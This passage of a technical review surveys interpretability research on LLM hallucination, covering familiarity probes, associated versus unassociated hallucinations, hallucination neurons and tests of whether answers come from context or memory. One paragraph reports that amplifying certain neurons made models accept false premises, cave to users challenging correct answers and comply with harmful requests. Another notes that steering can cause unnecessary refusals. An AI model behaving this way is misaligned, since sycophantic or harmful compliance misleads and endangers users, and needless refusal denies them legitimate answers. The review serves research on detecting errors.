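| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's internal states distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but there were few famous athletes it described correctly every time. It often identified the person correctly but added an invented achievement. A model can therefore be familiar with a name without knowing the facts about the person.

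The probes also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so they weren't just detecting odd invented names. They partly separated obscure names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. The models presumably knew almost nothing about either group, so some of the signal reflects the form of a name.

Brzezinka then looked only at famous athletes and tried to separate those the models described correctly from those they didn't. The results were inconsistent. In the smallest model, the most evenly balanced comparison had an AUROC of 0.584, barely above chance. The largest model reached 0.929 on one comparison, but that comparison included only nine athletes the model had described incorrectly. Brzezinka calls the result suggestive.

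Despite this signal, only two of the Bielik models' 2,520 sampled answers were refusals, and only one was hedged. A model can therefore have a readable internal signal that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names without having learned to decline when a name is unfamiliar. In Claude, a circuit connects the signal to declining, at least for the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues studied, but Bielik seems to have little or no such connection.

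The requested fact also matters to how often models fabricate when the subject is completely unfamiliar. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models on invented subjects and 15 kinds of relation. A single affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, can get from the subject to the attribute well for some relations and poorly for others. The better the map worked for a relation, the more often the models fabricated an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

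These correlations imply that the measure accounts for roughly a third to 70% of the variation between relations. None of the subjects existed, so differences in what the models knew about them can't explain this variation. A regular relation may make it easier to generate a plausible value without knowing the fact. An entity latent at the end of the name can't capture this effect if the relation comes later in the prompt, as in "Wilson Brown was born in", because the model hasn't yet processed the relation.

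### How well the findings hold up

Later work has reproduced the separation of known and unknown names better than it has reproduced the effects of steering. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.814 across entity types. A linear probe reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with the latent didn't improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

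Vicentino then switched off 200 latents together. This had a large effect compared with switching off random sets of the same size, but the effect was not useful. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. Because only 8% were correct to begin with, a very low rate for entities classed as known, it is hard to tell whether the experiment disrupted good recall or mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

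The table rates the main follow-up evidence by how much it adds to the original findings in Gemma 2 2B.

| Work | Models | Finding | Strength as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Repeats the separation and the effect of strong steering | Strong for both: independent test on new questions |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Similar latents, generally weaker steering effects | Moderate: different models, but the same researchers and method |
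| Brzezinka | Four Bielik models | Familiarity is readable in Polish | Moderate for familiarity: small groups, and no test of SAE latents |
| Vicentino | Qwen3.6-27B | Similar latent, no useful effect from steering it | Moderate for separation, evidence against steering |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Familiarity features suppress refusal | Weak as a general claim: a few selected prompts |

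*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of latents in a method for making a model forget chosen knowledge. The paper applies the finding but does not independently test it.

Che and Li also tested whether the latents matter at the strengths they normally reach. When they set the unknown-entity latent at the end of the name to near the 95th percentile of its ordinary activity, the share of questions the model declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that strong steering produces, which is higher than any they saw without intervention, raised the share by 12 points.

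Across 148 matched pairs of questions, the model declined those about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than those about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown-entity question to the known-entity one reproduced 12% of this gap, or about 3.4 points. Copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss a small effect.

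In another experiment, the hidden state at an entity's name contained what the model needed to answer questions about the entity, but the known-entity latent didn't carry that information. The experiment paired common and rare names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a game. Across 500 such pairs, the model answered 11.2 percentage points more questions correctly when they used the common name. Copying the entire hidden state from the end of the common name to the end of the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, while copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

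Familiarity may still affect refusal. Che and Li took the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities, which can include information that many latents share. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, copying it reproduced 27% of the gap, and removing the difference eliminated 61%. A single latent seems to capture only part of what a model represents about familiarity.

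### When the prompt describes the subject

None of the questions in these experiments came with a description of the subject, so the model had no answer to copy from the prompt. Suppose a prompt first says that Wilson Brown was born in Leeds in 1991 and then asks when Wilson Brown was born. At the first mention of the name, an entity latent can't respond to the description, because the model hasn't processed it yet. At the second mention, attention heads could bring in information from the description, which might change the latents' activations.

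If the unknown-entity latent still fires at the second mention, it correctly indicates that the weights hold little about him. But it would look the same whether the model gave the context-derived answer "1991" or ignored the description and fabricated "1987". If the known-entity latent fires instead, it may indicate that the model has enough information to answer, but it would not show where that information came from.

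The unknown-entity direction could also cause unnecessary refusals. Steering Gemma strongly along it made the model decline even when it knew the subject. If the direction has a similar effect at natural strengths, an unfamiliar name could make a model decline a question whose answer is in the prompt. Che and Li's results suggest that any such effect of the single latent is small, but they too used questions without descriptions.

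If the AttriWiki probes partly detect familiarity, they may be using the same signal as the entity latents, which separate familiar from unfamiliar names at the last token of the name. Researchers could test this by removing the known-unknown direction from the hidden states and measuring how much the probes' accuracy drops.

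## Can internal signals tell recall from fabrication?

The Bielik models recognized famous athletes but still got facts about them wrong. A signal that separates recall from fabrication therefore has to reflect how a model produced a particular answer, not only whether it recognizes the name. Most of the relevant experiments, however, originally aimed to detect whether an answer is true.

### Early probes for truth

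Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) showed that a small neural network trained on hidden states from true and false statements could tell the two apart, according to *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Gottesman and Geva (2024) used the state at the end of the subject's name to estimate what a model knows before it produces any tokens. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens and predicts the type of error.

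Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B's internal state at the last token of a request, before the model began to respond. Across 15 kinds of task, the classifier predicted with an average accuracy of 84% whether the response would contain a hallucination. But it transferred poorly between tasks, which suggests that it had not found a general marker of truth. A version trained on question answering was 65% accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

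A classifier of the same design was 80% accurate at distinguishing news from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, from news published after the model's release. These states therefore also contain information about familiarity.

### Two kinds of false answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that such probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something. Their example is Barack Obama, whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about him, or to claim that he was born there, when he was in fact born in Honolulu. (The paper's own "true" sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there and studied elsewhere, but any true link to the city would make the point.)

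Cheang and colleagues contrast this with a model that has no relevant information about a woman called Brenda Johnston but gives her birthplace as Portland. They call the Obama error an associated hallucination, because it depends on a learned association with the subject, and the Johnston error an unassociated hallucination. These correspond roughly to false recall and to fabrication that turns out to be false.

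To compare them, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 queries from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each false answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject and measured how far the output probabilities moved:

D = JS(p, p′).

Here p and p′ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ReDeEP also uses for its memory score. A false answer counted as associated if its D was above the average D for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The last row of the table follows from the counts.

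| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of all errors | 16.0% | 14.4% |

The share of errors that are associated hallucinations depends heavily on how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated hallucinations and 94% unassociated ones, so about 1% of its errors were associated. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so about 29% of its errors were associated.

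People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so associated hallucinations may be more common in ordinary use than the overall 16% suggests. But they may not be most frequent for the best-known people. If the three groups were equally large, the totals would imply that associated hallucinations made up about 19% of answers in the middle group. That would make sense if models store many associations with moderately famous people but fewer of the requested facts.

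### How the hidden states compare

Geva and colleagues traced recall from the subject's name, through attention, to the last token of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues looked for differences at each of these stages.

In LLaMA, the hidden states at the subject's name were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. In the middle layers, the sum of the vectors that attention heads carried from the subject to the last token was large for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller for unassociated ones. Earlier work by Yüksekgönül and colleagues had treated strong attention to the subject as a sign of a correct answer, but here it also accompanied many false answers.

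The states at the last token differed more clearly. In the early layers, states within each class had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, it fell to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. If little information from the subject reaches the last token, a prompt such as "The name of the father of X is" will produce similar states whoever X is.

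Cheang and colleagues measured the overlap between classes with the silhouette coefficient,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a state's average distance to others in its own class and b is its average distance to the other class. The coefficient is near 1 for well-separated classes and near 0 for overlapping ones. Between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, it averaged 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Mistral. Between associated hallucinations and correct answers, it was 0.002 and −0.001.

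The output probabilities followed the same pattern. The models concentrated probability on a few candidates for correct answers and associated hallucinations, giving low entropy, but spread it over many possible names for unassociated hallucinations.

### Detection and refusal

For each kind of hallucination, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUROC. The paper reports two different values for some Mistral results, so those cells contain both.

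| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 or 0.59 | 0.81 or 0.89 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 or 0.57 | 0.84 or 0.81 |

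Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did no better. Its AUROC was about 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones, since a model that recalls a falsehood tends to repeat it.

The hidden states contain some information about associated hallucinations, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The silhouette coefficient can still be close to zero because it compares distances across all dimensions, whereas a linear probe can use a small difference along one direction. But the signal is too weak for most practical uses. At the standard threshold of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe detected 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For the most popular subjects, where correct answers outnumber associated hallucinations by 52 to 14, these rates would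 mean about two false alarms for every associated hallucination detected.

An overall score can easily hide this weakness. For any single detector, AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average

A = πA_a + (1 − π)A_u,

where π is the associated share of errors, and A_a and A_u are the AUROCs for associated and unassociated hallucinations. With LLaMA's share of 16%, a detector that matched the best results for both kinds would score 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model's hidden states reveal whether its answers are true. In practice, training on both kinds together made the detectors worse, reducing the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

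Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to decline some questions while keeping their correct answers to others. When trained to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It also declined 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so the training gave it no apparent ability to tell false recall from true recall. When trained instead on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

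### Why a poor test of truth may be a better test of recall

Recalled answers can be true or false, so a signal that reflects an answer's source should look the same for both. We would therefore expect a recall signal to separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers but not associated ones, which matches the results.

Such a signal would still miss many errors, because recalled answers can be false. If a detector removed every unassociated hallucination from LLaMA's results and kept all other answers, about 29% of the remaining answers would be false, or 21% for the most popular subjects.

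The results don't show that the signal is specific to recall, because familiarity and confidence would produce much the same pattern. Page views, which require no access to the model's internals, reached 0.87 for LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations, and the probability of the answer reached 0.86. The best probe added only 6 or 7 points. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* similarly objects that high scores for hidden-state detectors don't show how much the hidden states add to signals available from the output.

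Cheang and colleagues also leave out the most direct test, a probe trained to separate associated from unassociated hallucinations. Both kinds are false, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting truth. The similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers suggests that it would work, but its success would be evidence of recall only if popularity were about equal in the two groups. The paper also has no separate category for fabrications that happen to be correct. It counts every correct answer as a factual association, even if blocking attention to the subject barely changed the answer.

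### What the labels build in

The labels come from blocking attention to the subject, so we would expect attention to the subject to distinguish the classes. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they also disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token. Both changes had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations but weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations. The researchers describe these results as independent validation.

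Disturbing the subject's hidden state and blocking attention to it are less independent tests than they sound. That state can affect the answer only through the attention of later tokens, so both tests interfere with the same route. The last-token test is more useful, although an output that puts most of its probability on one name has more room to change than one that spreads it over many.

Confidence may affect the labels in a similar way. Without access to the subject, a model asked for someone's father will presumably spread its probability over common names. D will be small if the model was already doing that with access to the subject, and large if it was confident of an unusual name. The rule therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated class, which helps explain why the answer's probability couldn't detect them. In Mistral, that probability had an AUROC of 0.46, so an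 associated hallucination had a higher probability than a correct answer slightly more than half the time.

Using an average as the threshold is also a problem, because a few high values can pull it above most of the correct answers. Suppose blocking attention gives four correct answers D values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so three of the four fall below it. A false answer with a D of 0.22 would count as unassociated even though it depended on the subject more than most of the correct answers did. The true share of errors that rely on associations could therefore be well above 16%.

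A model's answer can also depend on the subject's name when the model has stored nothing about the person. Asked for the father of an unknown man called Kenji Tanaka, a model would probably start with a Japanese given name. Blocking attention to the subject would change that prediction, perhaps by enough for the error to be classed as associated. Cheang and colleagues excluded questions about citizenship because models can guess the answers from such surface clues, but models can also do some of this guessing on questions about parents and spouses.

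The measurements that don't use attention are better evidence for their account. The labels don't depend on page views or the length of the subject's hidden state, yet by both measures associated hallucinations are much closer to correct answers than unassociated hallucinations are. However, the difference in length is only about 5%.

### Guesses that follow a strong pattern

Without using attention to label errors, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in detectors in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people. A person's surname determined attributes such as birthplace with a probability ρ that the researchers controlled, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on some of the profiles and tested whether detectors could recognize hallucinations.

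As ρ rose, every type of detector became less accurate, including linear probes on hidden states. Training models to decline questions about unknown people also became less effective, and models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million. For larger existing models, Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association by how often Wikipedia articles mentioned the entities in the question together with the model's answer. For the fifth of questions with the strongest associations, most detectors did barely better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B.

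This supports the view that strong associations make false answers hard to detect, but it also suggests that recall and fabrication are harder to separate. When a model guesses an unknown person's birthplace from the surname, it applies a general pattern rather than recalling anything about that person. The answer is a fabrication by the definition used here, yet it is increasingly hard to distinguish with a probe from a correct answer about someone in the model's training data.

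Recall and fabrication may become hard to tell apart because the model produces both kinds of answer in the same way. When ρ is close to 1, a model gains little from memorizing individual birthplaces, because it can infer them from surnames even for known people. Its correct answers then come from the same inference as its errors, not from recall.

### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) divided errors by whether the model could produce the correct answer. They sampled six answers to each question with a neutral prompt. If none was correct, they attributed the errors to missing knowledge. If all six were correct, they asked again with a different prompt and looked for errors on these questions the model had already answered correctly.

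Some of these prompts contained false answers to other questions, while others only asked the model to be factual and precise. Even a prompt of the second kind led Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across three models and two question sets, the new prompts produced errors on 4% to 24% of the questions the models had seemed to know.

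Simhi and colleagues then used a linear classifier to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was 60% to 70% accurate with the prompts that contained false answers and around 50% accurate with the others, compared with 33% for guessing. They describe this as moderate success.

The distinction matters for fixing errors, because adding an instruction to be accurate corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge but only 1% to 3% of those made from ignorance. However, it doesn't separate false recall from fabrication, because Simhi and colleagues look at whether the right answer was available. Cheang and colleagues look at what the wrong answer depended on. If a model has never stored 1890 for the Forth Bridge, both the false recall "1964" and the invention "1902" come from ignorance. A model that knows the right date could also make either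 mistake after a misleading prompt.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons that predict false answers. For each neuron j, they calculated

c_j = ‖v_j‖ / ‖v‖,

where v is the feed-forward layer's output and v_j is the part that comes from that neuron. They trained a classifier on trivia questions that a model had answered correctly ten times out of ten or wrongly ten times out of ten. A penalty on the weights reduced most of them to zero, leaving fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.

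On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate across six models. They also did well in most models on questions about invented entities, reaching up to 97%, but accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was only 43%, below the 51% for randomly chosen neurons. Any answer about an invented entity is fabricated, so this test includes no false recall to compare with fabrication. The training data don't separate the two either, because a model that repeats one false memory ten times and a model that invents ten different answers would both count as consistently wrong.

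Gao and colleagues believe that these neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. When they amplified the neurons, models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave in to users who challenged correct answers, and complied with harmful requests. If they are right, the neurons are a poor guide to the source of an answer, because over-compliance can lead a model either to take an answer from a misleading passage in the prompt or to invent one that fits a false premise.

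Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions from web searches. The particular neurons seem largely interchangeable, since 19 of the 22 selected for Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected.

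Cavus and colleagues' causal evidence is weak. Switching off the neurons they chose lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but removing a cause of hallucinations should have raised it. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall seems unrelated to the chosen neurons. They nevertheless count the result as confirmation of a causal effect because the fall was statistically significant.

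### Features for confused entities

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used SAE latents to detect hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B. They first found the layers where the latents for false answers moved furthest from the average for true ones, which were layers 23 to 35 of 42. They then scored each latent by how much it favoured the wrong word over the right one:

C_i = z_i d_i · (u_wrong − u_correct).

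Here z_i is the latent's strength, d_i is its direction, and each u is the vector the model uses to turn a hidden state into a score for that word. A linear probe on the 100 highest-scoring latents had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The next-best detector reached 0.84 and 0.79.

One latent was most active when the model confused related people, such as Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. These errors look like associated hallucinations, so a latent that reliably detected them would be evidence against Cheang and colleagues' view that such errors leave little trace. But Chen and colleagues chose this latent as one of four clear examples from the top 50, and they judged its consistency from the ten samples that activated it most. Another of the four was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, which suggests that some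 latents respond to particular wrong answers.

The overall results don't settle whether internal signals can tell recall from fabrication, because they group all false answers together. The paper also reports two in-distribution scores, 0.91 and 0.85, for what appears to be the same configuration with all 42 layers, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

### Reading the question and the answer together

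Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) challenge Cheang and colleagues most directly. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, they argue that hidden states do represent truthfulness, in two different ways. They mainly read the hidden state at the key words of the answer, such as "Columbia" for the capital of South Carolina. They trained a probe to detect hallucinations, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

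Across 12 models and four question sets, accuracy was higher on question-anchored cases, which also involved more popular entities. In answer-anchored cases, the probe gave much the same result when Luo and colleagues removed the question, so it may have been responding to how plausible the answer looked by itself. A separate probe distinguished question-anchored from answer-anchored cases with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models for which they list results.

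This division resembles the one between recall and fabrication, but it describes what information the probe used, not how the model produced the answer. A probe might need the question to classify "Chicago" as the wrong birthplace for Obama, or might classify a recalled name from the answer alone.

Luo and colleagues then adjusted attention between question and answer according to the predicted group. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this raised AUROC from 0.70–0.89 to 0.79–0.94, depending on the question set. Reading the state after the model has answered could help with false recall, because the state can then combine the question with the model's answer. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probes seem to have read the state before the answer.

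The main scores are averages over each question set, so even the highest can coexist with poor detection of false recall. If 16% of the errors were associated hallucinations, as in Cheang and colleagues' LLaMA results, a detector that ranked every unassociated hallucination correctly could reach an overall AUROC of 0.94 with only about 0.63 on the associated ones.

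## What do the signals show when the prompt and memory both contribute?

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and then asks where the tower is, and the model answers "Paris". If we delete the sentence, the model still answers "Paris", which suggests that it recalled the city. But if we change "Paris" to "Rome" in the sentence, the model answers "Rome", which suggests that it copied the answer from the prompt. This situation is probably common in systems that retrieve documents, because the documents repeat much of what models learn in training.

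### Three tests of one answer

The table gives invented probabilities for this case. The last two rows use a made-up "Velmar Tower" in both the sentence and the question, so memory cannot contribute.

| Prompt | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| "Paris" changed to "Rome" | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Velmar Tower, with the sentence | 0.96 | 0.00 |
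| Velmar Tower, without the sentence | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Necessity is how much the probability of the answer falls without the sentence. Sufficiency is how much the sentence raises it when memory can't help. Control is how far a change to the sentence produces the matching change in the answer:

necessity = 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02,

sufficiency = 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91,

control = 0.90 − 0.00 = 0.90.

The sentence contributed almost everything by the tests of sufficiency and control, but almost nothing by the test of necessity. These results are compatible because memory was also sufficient (the model gave "Paris" with a probability of 0.97 without the sentence), and when either of two sources is enough, neither is necessary. The control test shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but in the original prompt they agreed.

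All three tests rely on runs with a different prompt. An internal signal comes from the original run, where information from the prompt and memory may have been present at once. This is the signal's main advantage here, but it also makes it very hard to check.

### The label depends on the test

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, define the source of an answer as whatever controls it. They gave six models 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages each, then took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, and replaced it in the passages with a false one. They counted the answer as context-derived if the model then gave the false value, and as memory if it repeated the original. The share from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%.

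That share depended on how far the new value was from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the replacement date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The original questions and passages were the same at every distance, so the source of the original answers can't have changed. Replacement therefore seems to measure partly how readily a model accepts an implausible value, which is different from where its answer came from when the passage was unaltered.

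Removing one passage at a time and measuring the fall in the answer's probability agreed poorly with these labels, separating memory from context with an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667. The Eiffel Tower case suggests a reason. When the value is also stored in the model's parameters, deleting the passage has little effect, even if changing the value in the passage would change the answer.

Some answers fit neither label. In 140 of Qwen2.5-14B's records (25.7%), the answer contained the false value from the passage, the value from the model's memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as context-derived, which puts the model's memory share at 13.3%. Leaving them out would raise that share to 20%. When three people judged a sample of this model's answers, they disagreed with the automatic labels mostly on these mixed answers, which they tended to attribute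 to memory.

### AttriWiki's two-source test

Brink and colleagues gave a model SQuAD questions that it could already answer from memory, together with the original passages, which also contained the answers. Their AttriWiki probe classified 87.1% of the model's answers as context-derived. They conclude that models "overwhelmingly default to the contextual channel", but they treat the probe's output as if it were the model's behaviour.

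No independent label exists to check the figure, since the answer reads the same whether it came from the passage or from memory. A test that deletes the passage would label nearly every answer as memory, because the researchers chose questions that the model could answer without it.

The replacement test would probably label most of these answers as context. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B followed the changed passages in 84.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 91.8%, and the probe's 87.1% falls between the two. But their questions weren't limited to facts the models knew, and similar totals don't imply agreement on individual answers. If the probe and the replacement test each attributed 13% of answers to memory, the two sets might not overlap at all, and the methods would then disagree on 26% of answers.

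The probe's output estimates the probability that an answer belongs to the recalled class, not how much each source contributed. An output of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answer came from memory. Each of AttriWiki's training examples had only one intended source, so training didn't teach the probe what to output for a mixture.

### Answers that need both sources

Suppose a prompt states that a railway station opened ten years after the Forth Bridge and asks when the station opened. To answer 1900, the model has to take the interval from the prompt and recall that the bridge opened in 1890. Neither source is sufficient alone, whereas either one was in the Eiffel Tower case. The year 1900 doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model may have no stored association between it and the station. A probe with only two labels, context and memory, would still assign the answer to one of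 them.

A passage can also help a model recall something the passage doesn't contain, as the mention of France did in Jin and colleagues' experiments. If a description of the Forth Bridge that gives no date helps a model recall 1890, deleting the description will change the answer. The description is necessary, but the year comes from the weights, so the answer is still parametric recall.

A model can also copy from its own earlier text. It might recall that the bridge opened in 1890, write this down, and repeat the year two paragraphs later, when its attention heads can copy it from the response. A signal that detects copying would correctly identify the mechanism, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the year originally came from the prompt.

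Deletion has the same difficulty. *ContextCite* scores a selected statement by its probability given the prompt and everything the model has already written. Deleting a passage leaves that earlier text in place, so a repeated fact can seem independent of the passage that first supplied it. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing statements back through the earlier turns of a conversation, repeating the attribution at each step. On two sets of conversations, attention-based scores found the original source more often than ContextCite's scores did. Their recall was 89.5% to 94.1% on one set, compared with 83.2% to 84.5% for ContextCite, and 82.4% to 89.0% on the other, compared with 76.0% to 80.3%.

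### How instructions and earlier answers shift the balance

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how models respond when their own earlier answer conflicts with a document. The experiment paired 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with one-sentence documents giving false answers. In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, the model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the document. In a further test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

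The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document. The Llama and DeepSeek figures in the first column are averages over three equal groups of questions.

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
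| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. The source a model uses therefore depends heavily on the instruction, even when the document and the weights stay the same. Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions because they compared different situations. The document's quality matters most when it stands alone, the strength of the memory matters most when the document competes with an active memory, and the task matters most when it specifies a source.

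The evidence for the effect of memory strength comes from the second condition. GPT-5.5 followed the document for 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects but 71.0% of those about well-known ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for the well-known ones, which contradicts its results.) Gemini showed hardly any difference. The claim about document quality relies on earlier studies because this experiment didn't vary quality.

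A model that kept its answer in the second condition may have recalled it again or copied it from its own previous turn, and the scoring counts both as memory. The answer was also not necessarily a stored fact. Without a document, the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of their earlier answers were false recall or fabrication. DeepSeek's result needs particularly careful interpretation because 25.5% of its answers in this condition matched neither the document nor its earlier answer.

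### When memory helps a model use a passage

Memory may also contribute without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions for each of 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, numbers and dates, while keeping the text's structure and the reasoning each question required. A model that relied only on the passage should therefore have done about equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

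All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The 15.7-point fall highlighted in the abstract comes from one model on one type of question.

To see whether models were recalling the real answers, Tighidet and colleagues checked how many errors on the fictitious reasoning questions matched the answer from the original article. Only 1.0% to 3.2% did. Unfamiliar names might have made the real facts harder to recall, so they also tested four models on questions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still 1.95% to 3.22%. They conclude that familiarity affects reasoning in some way other than by replacing it with a stored answer.

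This holds for the errors on the fictitious texts, but it is weak evidence about the correct answers on the real ones. A model could often have recalled those answers or worked them out from the passage, as in the Eiffel Tower case, so some of its advantage on real texts could come from recall that the error analysis can't detect. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious text.

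If familiarity helps models reason about a passage, an answer worked out entirely from facts in the passage may still depend partly on memory. Calling that answer context-derived would describe its content correctly but leave out memory's part in producing it. A component score such as ReDeEP's PKS could be high for such an answer.

Both studies measured only behaviour, not internal states, but they suggest two tests for an internal signal of an answer's source. The signal should change when an instruction moves the model from using the document to using its own knowledge, and it shouldn't indicate recall just because a name is familiar.

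### Input ablation as an external standard

An internal signal needs something outside itself to agree with, and the best-developed candidate is input ablation, which removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one sentence or passage at a time. ContextCite removes random subsets. Let v_i be 1 if sentence i stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(v) be the probability of the original answer. ContextCite fits

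ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

and uses each weight w_i as that sentence's score. A penalty sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

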